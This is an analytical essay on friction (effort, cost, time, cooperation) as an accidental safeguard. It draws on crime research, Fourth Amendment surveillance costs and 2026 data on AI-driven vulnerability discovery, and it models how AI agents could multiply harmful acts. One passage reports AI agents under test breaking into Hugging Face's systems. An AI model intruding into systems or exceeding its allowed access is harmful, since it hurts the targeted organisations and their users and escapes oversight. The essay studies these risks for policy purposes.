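# Friction as an unplanned safeguard, and what is lost when AI agents make action cheap

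## What friction is and how it can protect by accident

Writers on law, crime and software use "friction" to mean the effort, money, time or help from other people that an act requires. Most friction is only a nuisance, but some also prevents harm, often without anyone planning it, because people who might have done something harmful find it too much trouble. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer, now do much of this troublesome work at low cost. How much protection friction gave and what could replace it are therefore practical questions.

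West Germany made helmets compulsory on faster motorcycles in 1976 and on slower ones in 1978, but attached no penalty until August 1980, when it introduced on-the-spot fines. The law was meant to reduce road deaths, but it also reduced theft. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, found that the rule had no effect on thefts per registered motorcycle while it lacked a penalty, and that by 1986 thefts had fallen to less than 40% of the 1980 level. Someone who steals a motorcycle on impulse, for example to get home late at night, seldom has a helmet with him, and after 1980 a rider without one soon drew attention.

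Other explanations fit badly. All other forms of theft in the country rose by 21% over the same six years. Thieves did not simply switch to other vehicles, since motorcycle thefts fell by about 100,000 between 1980 and 1986 while car thefts rose by only about 6,000. Bicycle thefts rose for two years and then fell well below their starting level, although a change in insurance rules may have made owners less likely to report them. In London, motorcycle thefts fell by 24% in the year after the city's own helmet law of 1973, and Natarajan and Clarke (1994), in *Role of Helmet Laws in Preventing Motorcycle Theft in Madras, India*, reported the same effect in Madras.

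An implicit safeguard is a feature of the world that prevents harm although nobody put it there to do so. A designed safeguard is a rule, check or device that somebody introduced to prevent harm. The same thing can be both. The helmet law was a designed safeguard against head injuries and an implicit one against theft, so each label makes sense only in relation to a particular harm.

The four forms of friction are partly interchangeable. For example, a person with no free afternoon can pay someone else to stand in a queue, spending money instead of time. The need for other people differs from the other three forms because a person can refuse to cooperate.

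### Prohibition, punishment and impossibility

A little notation helps to keep friction apart from three things that resemble it. The economist Gary Becker proposed that people break a law when they expect to gain more than the penalty will cost them, after allowing for the chance of escaping it. The legal scholar Harry Surden relies on this account in an essay on privacy, *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007). If *b* is the gain, *s* the penalty and *p* the chance of having to pay it, the condition for going ahead is *b* > *ps*. But an act also costs something to carry out, whether or not anyone forbids it. Call that cost *c*, and the condition becomes

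*b* > *c* + *ps*.

Friction is *c*. Punishment works through *ps* and comes after the act, if at all. A prohibition is a rule, and without enforcement it barely changes *c* or *ps*, except for people who obey rules on principle. Until 1980, the German helmet rule was effectively unenforced against thieves, so it barely changed either term for them. If an act is physically impossible, no amount of *c* will make it possible.

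The helmet case involves both *c* and *p*. After 1980 a thief could accept a slightly higher *c* by bringing a helmet, or ride without one and accept a much higher *p*. Mayhew and colleagues supposed that professionals, who steal to resell, would bring a helmet and treat it as a new tool of the trade. The people who gave up were presumably those who had not planned a theft in advance.

In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), the political scientist Margaret Roberts distinguished two kinds of censorship in China. Censorship by fear threatens punishment and falls mainly on journalists, activists and people with large followings. Censorship by friction affects nearly everyone else by making information take more time or money to reach. Her main example of friction is the Great Firewall, the system that blocks many foreign websites. Anyone can get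 round it with a virtual private network (VPN), but surveys found that only 3 to 5% of urban residents use one. When researchers asked people who knew how the firewall could be bypassed why they did not do it, many said they had no reason to, did not know how, or found it too bothersome, and very few mentioned fear.

Roberts also calls the firewall a regressive tax, because the people who get past it tend to be richer and better educated. The case also shows that friction hinders people in the same way whatever their purpose, whether they want to read the news or steal.

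### Three tests

A slow paper archive is a clear example of an implicit safeguard. Court files in the United States contain social security numbers and financial details, and a single case can produce thousands of pages. Surden points out that before courts put records online, anyone who wanted such a detail had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for one bulky file after another, and read through them. This was legal, and a determined investigator with one target could do it in a few days, but the effort prevented casual searches through everybody's files for whatever might turn up.

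The US Supreme Court recognised this effect in 1989, when it held that the Freedom of Information Act did not require the government to release its compiled criminal record of a private citizen. The Court wrote of the record's "practical obscurity", a term that first appears in that ruling, according to the Society of American Archivists. The entries might be in public files in a dozen places, but the labour of collecting them had kept them private in practice. With that ruling, the law began to protect deliberately some of the privacy that scattered paper records had protected by accident.

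A locked door is a designed safeguard that works by friction. People with tools and patience can get past a lock, so it mostly stops those who are less determined to get in. Research on cars supports this. Farrell and Brown (2015) found that better vehicle security reduced joyriding and theft for a lift home sooner, and by more, than theft for resale. They also found that crime by adolescents fell disproportionately, which would fit novices giving up more easily.

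The history of car locks also shows that friction on one route protects very little when an equally good route stays easy. When Britain required steering-column locks on new cars around 1970, new cars fell from 20.9% of all stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, a guide for crime analysts, reports that total car theft hardly changed because thieves took older cars instead. It adds that the locks do seem to have reduced theft for temporary use over a longer period. An older car is nearly as good as a new one for a thief who wants to drive off in it, but a bicycle is a poor substitute for a motorcycle, which is probably why the German thefts did not reappear elsewhere.

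The third test is the delay after a wrong password. Apple lets an iPhone user mistype the passcode three times without a wait, then imposes a wait of one minute after the fourth error, five after the fifth, and so on up to eight hours after the ninth. Nine wrong guesses therefore bring a little over twelve hours of waiting. This designed safeguard, whose friction consists entirely of time, works well because the wait falls mostly on attackers. An owner who mistypes a few times waits a minute at most, while someone trying thousands of combinations waits half a day over the first nine and is locked out at the tenth. Unplanned friction is rarely so well targeted; the paper archive, for example, delayed honest historians as long as it delayed snoops.

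### Where the idea came from

Surden put the argument in legal terms. He started from the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's definition, under which a person holds a right of this kind when others have a duty not to do something to him. Surden observed that practical difficulty can stop people from doing something, just as law can. Where a society relies on such a difficulty in place of a law, he proposed to treat the person it shields as having a "structural right". He called the unplanned difficulties latent structural constraints, to distinguish them from explicit ones such as a fence or encryption.

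This vocabulary makes a certain kind of loss visible. When a legislature repeals a privacy law, everyone can see that people have lost a right. A new technology may have the same result by removing the friction that protected them, without anyone having decided to take that protection away. Surden's main example was the radio tag that shops might attach to goods. Two cans of the same drink carry the same barcode, so nobody can tell from a discarded can who bought it. If each can has a tag with its own number, someone with a tag reader can link the discarded can to the customer. No statute protected people against that, because none had been needed.

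Surden's claim is weaker than the word "right" suggests, which makes it easier to defend against the objection that an accident cannot confer a right. He says only that the absence of a law is poor evidence of a decision to leave people unprotected, and that policymakers should therefore ask whether to protect them. That can be true even if nobody ever judged that people were entitled to the obscurity of paper files, and even if a legislature would have decided that court records should be easy to search. He reduces the inquiry to three questions: which obstacle a technology lowers, which unwanted behaviour that obstacle was holding back, and what else could restrain that behaviour while leaving the useful applications alone. The third question matters because unplanned obstacles are crude and block harmless acts along with harmful ones, so copying the old obstacle in full would usually be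 a mistake.

He is less convincing on how these constraints operate. He describes them as nearly binary, with behaviour either inhibited or free. That fits a software rule that refuses a command, but not an archive, where each time searching gets easier, a few more people search who want the information a little less.

*Beware Trivial Inconveniences* (2009), a short blog post by Scott Alexander, did much to spread the idea that small obstacles put people off. Shops advertise an $800 television with a $200 rebate, confident that many buyers will never send in the form. Hardly anyone submitted articles to one blog when they had to email them to a moderator, but many of the same people wrote freely once a sister site let them post directly. Alexander's main example was the Great Firewall, which he bypassed in an internet café with a free proxy. He admits he knows of no theory that unifies these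 cases. In the notation above, people behave as if a small *c* were much larger than it is.

A later experiment complicates the leading example. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave randomly chosen university students in Beijing free tools for bypassing the firewall for 18 months. Nearly half never used them, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Inconvenience therefore cannot have been the only obstacle, since even with most of it removed, the students did not want to read the news. The researchers also encouraged a subgroup to visit such sites for four months. These students kept reading them after the encouragement ended, and about 23% of those newly exposed later paid for access themselves.

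Making something easier to do may not lead many more people to do it if few want to. Small obstacles work well only against people whose desire to act is weak, so they can't be relied on to stop someone determined. When the Chinese authorities suddenly blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong, people who were used to the service downloaded what Roberts believes were millions of VPNs.

In *Levels of Friction* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets out a scale of how hard it is to do something. At level 0 an act is automatic or heavily subsidised, at level 1 it is legal and easy, and at level 2 it is available but annoying. At level 3 it is illegal or tricky and carries some risk of trouble. At level 4 the authorities actively try to stop it, as with murder, and at level 5 they will "move the world" to do so, as with nuclear weapons. At level 6 it is physically impossible. His favourite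 example is sports betting in the United States, which went from level 2 to level 1 and was suddenly advertised widely. He considers this change a mistake, although he does not want betting banned.

The scale measures how hard an act is in practice, whatever the reason. This is a weakness here because levels 3 to 5 combine friction, prohibition and punishment into a single number. A technology that reduces effort without changing the criminal law will affect only part of what that number measures.

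Zvi holds that friction is bad by default, except where it is "load bearing". He gives five reasons why it might be. The act may be antisocial, so we want less of it. The act may be harmless when a few people do it but ruinous when someone exploits it at scale, like returning goods under a generous policy. The effort may itself convey the message, as in a handwritten thank-you letter. Friction may ration something scarce, such as the attention of an employer who reads job applications. Finally, making one option easier while the alternatives stay hard shifts people's choices toward it. Only the first reason concerns acts that are bad in themselves. In the middle three, the act is innocent and causes trouble only when it becomes so easy that its frequency or meaning changes.

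These authors write about friction that was already there or that a government imposes. A separate literature recommends adding friction to software as a designed safeguard, under names such as "positive friction", the term Chen and Schmidt (2024) use in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*.

### What an AI agent makes cheap

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Asked to find court records on a person, it can locate the databases, fill in the request forms, read the documents and write up the result. Human oversight is people's ability to watch and judge what such a system does, and to stop, correct or reverse it.

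An agent reduces the effort of carrying out an act, which is *c* in the formula, but it need not change the other terms. Somebody still has to want the result, and the Beijing students are evidence that this desire can be scarcer than the means to act on it. An agent may also misread its instructions and do something nobody wanted, and the person then loses the time to notice the mistake that doing the work themselves would have given them. The person who set the agent to work can remain answerable for what it does, as long as others can trace the act to them.

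Somebody has to see an act before anyone can trace or stop it, and the old friction often meant that somebody did. The visitor to the paper archive had to deal with a clerk, who could remember a face or ask a question. When the files are online and an agent reads them, no clerk is there to ask why one visitor has requested four hundred files in a morning.

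## The argument that cheap action removes safeguards

The missing clerk is one instance of a general worry about AI agents. Spelled out, it is an argument with four premises:

1. Friction prevented a meaningful share of harmful acts.
2. People sized their laws, review procedures and security practices for the volume of acts that friction allowed.
3. AI agents cut that friction sharply.
4. No replacement appears by itself in time.

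If all four are true of some kind of act, harmful acts of that kind will keep outgrowing the institutions that deal with them until somebody deliberately builds a new safeguard. This conclusion covers only harmful acts. Friction also hinders many good ones, so a person could accept the argument and still welcome the removal of friction.

If nearly everyone who does harm is determined to do it, friction prevented little, and harmful acts should stay about level when they take less effort and the law does not change. The British car thieves who switched to older cars fit the description of determined offenders fairly well, but most of the German motorcycle thieves seem to have given up. Friction probably prevents more of some kinds of harm than of others.

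The claim about sizing is false where institutions have plenty of spare capacity, or where a safeguard works equally well at any volume. The iPhone's passcode delay, for example, needs no staff and slows a million guessers as effectively as one. The claim is most plausible where a person has to handle each case.

Computer security offers some direct evidence on sizing. The industry numbers each publicly disclosed software flaw in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecasts the yearly total, partly so that security teams can plan how much patching to expect. Its median forecast for 2026 was about 59,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), although the top of its range was near 118,000. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm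 VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. That was already 70% more than the median forecast.

The extra work falls unevenly. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported that in June FIRST told teams that maintain code to expect roughly double the work, and teams that only install patches to expect a steady load. So even within one industry, the claim about sizing can be true for some teams but not others.

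The claim that agents cut friction would be wrong if the work an agent takes over was never what made the act difficult, or if checking and redoing the agent's work took as much effort as the agent saved. The claim that no replacement appears would be wrong if ordinary incentives produced a new safeguard, without anyone planning it, before much harm occurred.

### A threshold model

Under the condition *b* > *c* + *ps*, the gain has to exceed the value of the effort plus the expected penalty. We can use this to work out how much difference it could make if acting took less effort. Suppose a million people each have one chance to make a false refund claim. The fine is $600 and one offender in ten has to pay it, so the expected penalty is $60. Forging the paperwork takes an afternoon, which people value at $100.

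Gains differ from person to person. Suppose they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $20, so that most people would gain very little and a few would gain a lot. Under this distribution the share of people whose gain exceeds *x* dollars is *e*^(−*x*/20), and the number of acts is

1,000,000 × *e*^(−(*c* + *ps*)/20).

With an effort cost of $100, the threshold is $160 and about 335 people make a false claim. If an agent does the paperwork for $1, the threshold drops to $61 and about 47,400 people make one. The number of false claims rises 141-fold, even though the law, the fine and the chance of having to pay it are unchanged.

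That factor, *e*^(99/20), depends only on the fall in effort cost relative to the mean gain, so it would be the same at any expected penalty. To get back to 335 acts by punishment alone, the authorities would have to raise the expected penalty by the full $99, to $159.

Everyone who newly acts has a gain between $61 and $160. The result therefore depends on how many people are in that range compared with how many are above it. The range can be nearly empty, as it was among the students Chen and Yang studied in Beijing, few of whom wanted foreign news.

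The result is also weaker if the distribution has a heavier tail, meaning that very large gains are more common. Suppose the share of people whose gain exceeds *x* is (1 + *x*/20)^(−2). The mean is still $20, but about 12,300 people act at the old level of effort and about 61,000 at the new one. The rise is only fivefold because many of those with the most to gain were already making false claims. The number of additional acts is almost the same as under the earlier distribution, about 48,600 compared with 47,000, but the authorities were already used to 12,300 cases and would need to grow only fivefold to keep up.

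If enforcement capacity is fixed, false claims rise much further. In the exponential case, the authorities originally caught about 34 people a year. Suppose they could catch up to 100. When the effort cost falls and 47,400 people make false claims, the chance of being caught drops to about one in 500, and the expected penalty falls from $60 to just over $1. More people then find a false claim worthwhile, which lowers the chance further. The number of false claims settles at about 948,000, with nearly everyone who would gain more than a dollar making one.

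| Gains and enforcement | Acts at $100 of effort | Acts at $1 of effort | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential gains, one in ten caught | 335 | 47,400 | 141 times |
| Heavier-tailed gains, one in ten caught | 12,300 | 61,000 | 5 times |
| Exponential gains, at most 100 people caught | 335 | 948,000 | about 2,800 times |

To keep the chance of being caught at one in ten after the effort cost falls, the authorities would have to catch about 4,740 people instead of 34. If they instead improve their methods before the cost falls, so that they catch 26.5% of offenders, the expected penalty is $159, acts stay at 335, and they need to catch only 89 people, which is within their limit. If they bring in the same methods after the surge, they face nearly a million offenders and can still catch only 100. The outcome in this example therefore depends mostly on whether the authorities act "in time",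 as the fourth premise puts it.

The dollar figures are invented, and the model leaves out a good deal. Many people wouldn't make a false claim whatever the financial incentive. Those willing to make one would have only a vague idea of their chance of being caught, so deterrence would weaken over months or years, which might give the authorities time to expand. On the other hand, the model lets each person act only once, while someone with an agent could make claims all day.

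### What an agent's work costs

The assumed fall from $100 to $1 can be checked against current prices. Some of the best figures come from OpenAI's measurements of its own staff. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the list prices outside customers pay. The 90th percentile was $23,000 a day. An earlier OpenAI report put the median at just over $600 a day in mid-August.

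So AI use is far from free, but $2,400 buys a lot of work. Each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a news story about the same report. Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 gives about $420 per agent workday. This is a rough estimate, because the spending figure is a median and the workload figure may be an average.

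If that working day lasts eight hours, ten minutes of an agent's time costs about $9. Using $9 instead of $1 in the exponential example gives about 31,700 false claims, still 95 times the original number. The argument can therefore hold even when an agent costs well over a dollar, provided the act is short. A task that takes an agent several days costs more than a thousand dollars, so money is still a source of friction.

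Agents also fail. OpenAI estimates that in October they completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The company warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

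If an attempt costs *k*, checking the result costs *v*, and a fraction *q* of attempts succeed, the average cost of a success is (*k* + *v*)/*q*. Suppose an attempt costs $5 and checking it takes $10 worth of a person's time. At a success rate of 46%, each success costs about $33 with checking and about $11 without. A researcher can't skip the checking, because a wrong result may be worse than none, but someone who sends out false refund claims can, because the shop checks them for him and a rejected claim usually costs him nothing. Unreliable agents may therefore cut the cost of careless acts, which include a lot of petty harm, by more than they cut the cost of careful ones.

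A 2026 break-in shows how an agent can exchange one form of friction for another. In July OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion took hours, where a person would probably have needed weeks, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). But hundreds of agents took part, as the newsletter AI as Normal Technology points out, so the money required may have fallen much less than the time. Even if such attacks remain expensive, their speed weakens the protection of anyone who relied on attacks being slow.

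Agents can also do more than before. Most reach the outside world through tools, small programs that follow a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 of these tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026, and sorted them by whether they let an agent read data, analyse it or change something. Tools that change something, such as those that send emails, edit files or move money, grew from 27% to 65% of use.

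That is good evidence that agents now act where they used to look things up, but weaker evidence about harm. Software tools made up 90% of downloads, and most of the tools that change things serve work of medium importance, such as editing files. Stein also could not see whether anyone used a tool after downloading it. Stein states that agents act faster and more cheaply than people, but the study did not measure their costs. Giving an agent a new ability is also getting cheaper, because developers were building 62% of new tool packages with AI help by February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

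AI as Normal Technology raises a different doubt. It argues that most cybercriminals use quite simple technology and are held back by the difficulty of turning access into money. If this is right, an agent that makes it easy to break into computers reduces an obstacle that was never the main one. The premise that agents make action easy is strong for acts that consist almost wholly of searching, writing, filling in forms or testing code, but weaker for acts that also need an accomplice or a bank account in a false name.

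### Software flaws as a test of replacement

Finding a serious flaw in a program used to take rare skill and a lot of time, and many flaws did no harm for years because nobody knew about them. That difficulty was an implicit safeguard, and AI has removed much of it in 2026. The industry counts the flaws that people record, exploit and repair, which makes it possible to examine whether anything has replaced that safeguard.

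By mid-November, the number of security flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than double the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck credits most of the rise to AI. The share that attackers use in real attacks has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). This could mean that most of the newly found flaws are harmless and that the difficulty of finding them had not been protecting much.

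But a steady share of a doubled total still means more exploited flaws. By mid-November, VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its catalogue of exploited ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that it identified 884 in the whole of 2025, so the count was already 54% higher.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 newly exploited flaws from January to June, only 10% more than in the previous six months, while recorded flaws rose by 45%. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of their publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. Of the 1,061 flaws Garrity traced to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. He concluded that people had overhyped the danger relative to the evidence, but warned that attacks often come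 months or years after a flaw is published.

If VulnCheck's counting method stayed the same, it added another 868 exploited flaws in the four and a half months after June, and the monthly pace rose from about 80 to about 190. Some of the additions may reflect older attacks that were discovered late. Still, the calm first half of the year is a poor guide to the second, and Garrity's caution about delay seems better founded than his verdict on the hype.

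The 1.4% is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, and some have gone back and recorded old flaws, so the total has grown partly because of changes in record-keeping. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of these figures, therefore shows recorded and exploited flaws side by side and never divides one by the other. Second, the number of exploited flaws depends on which list is used. Only around 200 of roughly 95,000 flaws from 2026 were on the US government's list in November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), and in July Business Standard reported no rise on that list. But the government's list leaves out many exploited flaws. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers, and of the 61 newly exploited flaws it saw them use in the first half of the year, only 12 had reached the government's list.

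Attackers have also become quicker. Garrity found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Clubic describes an extreme case in which somebody tried to exploit a flaw in a supermarket refrigeration controller 1 hour and 40 minutes after the details appeared in the US database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes for the device in March, so its owners could only disconnect it from the internet or replace it.

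Repairs have lagged most visibly in open-source software, which is maintained by small groups of people, many of them volunteers. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also searched open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. By 2 November it had reported 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed in the ledger, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Nearly 12,000 of the findings and 15 of the fixes had been added in the preceding two months.

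The gap between 37,966 and 217 overstates the problem, because most of the findings had not reached anyone who could repair them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) gives a fairer comparison, between the 217 fixed flaws and the 4,866 still waiting after Anthropic reported them to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. VulnCheck found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger lists as fixed. Some findings also need no repair. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic did not describe security flaws.

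Even after these corrections, flaws in open-source software are clearly being found faster than maintainers fix them. Maintainers had already fallen behind by late May, when they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported and some had asked the company to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company as saying at the time that the contrast between how easy flaws are to find and how hard they are to fix was a major challenge for security.

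### When cheaper defence keeps up

One reply is that AI makes defence easier too. A tool that finds flaws for an attacker will also find them for the software's owner, who has better access to the code and can fix them permanently. Several of the same sources support this. Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update in July, 401 of which its own staff had found. The equivalent update a year earlier fixed 11. Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Garrity thinks that giving defenders access to advanced models helps them more than it helps attackers, at least for now.

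Repairs are speeding up as well. The security company Synack found that its customers took an average of 38 days to fix a flaw in 2025, down from 63 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). These organisations pay for security testing, so they are probably quicker than most. The security firm Recorded Future told Business Standard that the average time to exploit a flaw had dropped from 72 hours to 24 in a year. VulnCheck's median of 80 days is much longer, presumably because the two firms measure different things. But if an attack does come within a day, a repair that takes 38 days will be too late to prevent it.

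The reply is strongest where one organisation owns the software, has a reason to protect it and can send a repair to every user, as Google does with Chrome. When Google fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against anyone who installs the update, so money spent on defence protects many people. Open-source maintainers may have the same access to the code and as much desire to fix it, but they have far less time. The supermarkets with the unsupported controller could not repair it however easy it became to find flaws.

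Which step of defence speeds up also matters. Suppose that finding a flaw takes ten days, and that repairing it and installing the repair take thirty. If the search becomes instantaneous, the defender's total falls only from forty days to thirty. An attacker who needs ten days to find the flaw and five to write an attack may become able to do each in hours. The balance holds only if the defender's slowest step speeds up about as much as the attacker's, and at present that step usually involves a person who must decide whether the flaw is real and whether the repair is safe.

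Hurrying that person also carries risks. Emergency patches now reach important systems within hours, often without full testing, and experts quoted in The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026) think these patches are a likely cause of several recent outages. Slower updates had given people time to catch bad patches before they spread, an accidental safeguard that defenders can lose when they speed up to keep pace with attackers.

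All of the successes in software took some planning. Google's came closest to being unplanned, since a company that sells software has commercial reasons to repair it. Glasswing had to give defenders a head start deliberately, because a model that helps everyone equally gives them no extra time. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, likewise treat the use of AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly as something to prepare in advance. *AI as Normal Technology* leaves open which side agents will favour in the end, but considers the risk to defenders great enough to justify acting now. Evidence that defence can keep up when somebody organises it is encouraging, but it is compatible with the claim that no replacement for friction appears by itself.

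In the threshold model, cheaper defence works by raising *c* or *p*. A shop can use AI to compare every refund claim with its sales records, which makes a false claim harder to prepare and easier to detect. It can also check more claims as more arrive. The shop will pay for this because it bears the loss. The people whose details are in old court files are worse off than the shop because they don't control the archive, may not know that anyone has searched it, and cannot buy a defence for it.

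## Cost as a limit on how many people can be targeted

Searching old court files took days for each person, so nobody searched everyone's. An investigator with a hundred days could look into perhaps thirty people and had to leave the rest alone, whatever she thought of them. She therefore needed some reason for choosing each person, and if she worked for somebody, she probably had to explain her choices when she asked for staff or money.

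The cost of targeting each person protects most people, because nobody powerful takes much interest in them. It does little for the people an investigator most wants to target, whom the investigator may have chosen out of prejudice or spite. But high costs do rule out harms that depend on covering a whole population.

### A car in Washington's highest court

The best-known statement of this idea comes from *United States v. Jones* (2012), a US Supreme Court case in which police had fixed a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police who want to search usually need a warrant, which a judge grants only if they show good reason to expect evidence in a particular place. All nine justices agreed that the tracking was a search, but they disagreed about why. Five relied on the physical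 trespass of attaching the device. Justice Samuel Alito and three others relied on the length of the monitoring. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, one of the five, also agreed with Alito's group about the length of the monitoring.

Alito had to explain why four weeks of GPS tracking was different from watching a car on a public road, which the Court had allowed without a warrant in 1983. He argued that the difference was cost. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Four weeks of constant watching would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft. Only an unusually important investigation could have justified that, so most people could safely assume it wasn't being done to them. Alito joked that in the 18th century it would have required a very tiny constable hiding in a coach. Bankston and Soltani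 (2014) took the title of *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* from this joke and set out to supply the cost figures that his opinion lacked.

Alito's reasoning fits a theory that the legal scholar Orin Kerr had published a few months earlier in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011). Kerr argued that judges adjust the law to keep the balance of power between police and suspects roughly constant. They tighten the rules when a new technology makes evidence much easier for the government to obtain, and loosen them when it makes evidence much harder to obtain. Surden had urged policymakers to ask what should replace a lost obstacle, and in Kerr's account judges had been doing this for generations.

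Bankston and Soltani clearly endorse only tightening the limits on police. But if judges should restore the old balance when police gain power, it is hard to see why they shouldn't also restore it when suspects gain power. The legal scholar Paul Ohm questioned how well the theory handles a technology that strengthens both sides. AI agents probably strengthen both, because they can help a detective read records and a fraudster write letters. A judge who doesn't know which side has gained more cannot use the theory to decide whether to tighten or loosen the limits.

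Slobogin (2012), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objected that Kerr's theory of equilibrium-adjustment does not easily explain many of the Court's decisions and gives little help with the hardest ones. Later decisions better support the theory as a description of what judges do. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* quotes Kerr as calling it the Court's "adopted methodology". Slobogin's objection about hard cases remains the stronger one, because the theory gives judges a direction but doesn't specify how far to go.

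### What it costs to follow someone

Bankston and Soltani modelled the cost of having federal agents secretly follow one car, day and night, through a city and its suburbs. They counted only marginal costs, mainly wages, fuel and service fees, and left out equipment and analysis of the results. An FBI agent of average experience cost about $131,000 a year and worked about 2,600 hours, or about $50 an hour. A target can easily spot or lose a single agent on foot, so a covert team uses five, at $250 an hour.

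| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $33,600 |
| Covert team of five on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car with two agents | $105 | $70,560 |
| Covert team in five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper, followed by one car | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone tracking through the phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

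A beeper is a radio transmitter that agents hide on the car and follow from a few miles away. This takes two agents instead of five, but they still have to be on duty the whole time. A GPS device takes two agents an hour to install and another hour to remove, and the service costs $40 a month, so the total is $240 whether the tracking lasts a day or four weeks. Tracking a phone needs no agents in the field. The table gives a wide range of costs for it because American phone companies charged different amounts in 2009.

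Following someone covertly by car for four weeks cost 770 times as much as tracking them by GPS. With $1.85 million, a police force could follow ten people for that long with teams of cars, or track 7,700 by GPS.

The number of agents limited how many people the FBI could follow even more than money did. After the *Jones* ruling, the FBI said it had to get warrants for about 3,000 GPS devices or turn them off. Bankston and Soltani calculate that covertly following that many people would require 15,000 agents on duty at once, more than the 13,785 the Bureau employed. The real shortfall was much larger because no agent can work around the clock. On the 50-hour week assumed in the estimates, keeping five agents on duty at all times takes about 17, so the entire FBI could have followed about 820 people if its agents did no other work.

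### Is a tenfold fall the right test?

Bankston and Soltani use these figures to propose a rule of thumb that if a new technique costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance would cost without it, people have lost a protection and the Fourth Amendment should apply. They offer this as one factor among several for judges to weigh. The rule fits the Court's tracking cases. Over 28 days, covert car pursuit costs about 2.6 times as much as tracking with a beeper, and the Court allowed beepers on public roads. A beeper costs nearly 300 times as much as GPS, and five justices objected to long-term GPS tracking.

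Bankston and Soltani concede that their cut-off of ten is somewhat arbitrary and defend it as easy to apply. On the 28-day figures, any cut-off between 3 and 290 would have sorted those cases equally well. Using a ratio makes some sense, because a force with a fixed budget can watch ten times as many people when the cost per person falls to a tenth. But the rule treats a rise from 3 people to 30 the same as a rise from 300,000 to 3 million, which would be far more dangerous.

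Whether the rule applies also depends on how long the surveillance lasts. A GPS device costs $240 however briefly police use it, so it becomes ten times cheaper than a beeper only after about 21 hours. Police could therefore track anyone with GPS for most of a day without triggering the rule.

It is also difficult to decide what to compare the new technique with. Bankston and Soltani use the previous generation of technology, relying on Kerr's view that judges may choose any point before the change. Comparing only with the previous generation allows a protection to disappear in stages. If three new techniques each cost a fifth of the one before, the rule never applies, even though the cost has fallen by a factor of 125.

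The reverse can happen too. If drones could tail a car for $3 an hour, GPS tracking at $0.36 would cost about an eighth as much. A literal reading of the rule would then leave people without protection against GPS tracking, even though they had become easier to follow. The high price of the old method had protected them, so it makes sense to compare GPS tracking with what that method cost when they relied on that protection. A fixed baseline, such as the cost of the covert team in five cars, would deal with both problems, though judges would have to update it for inflation and agree on which old method it represents.

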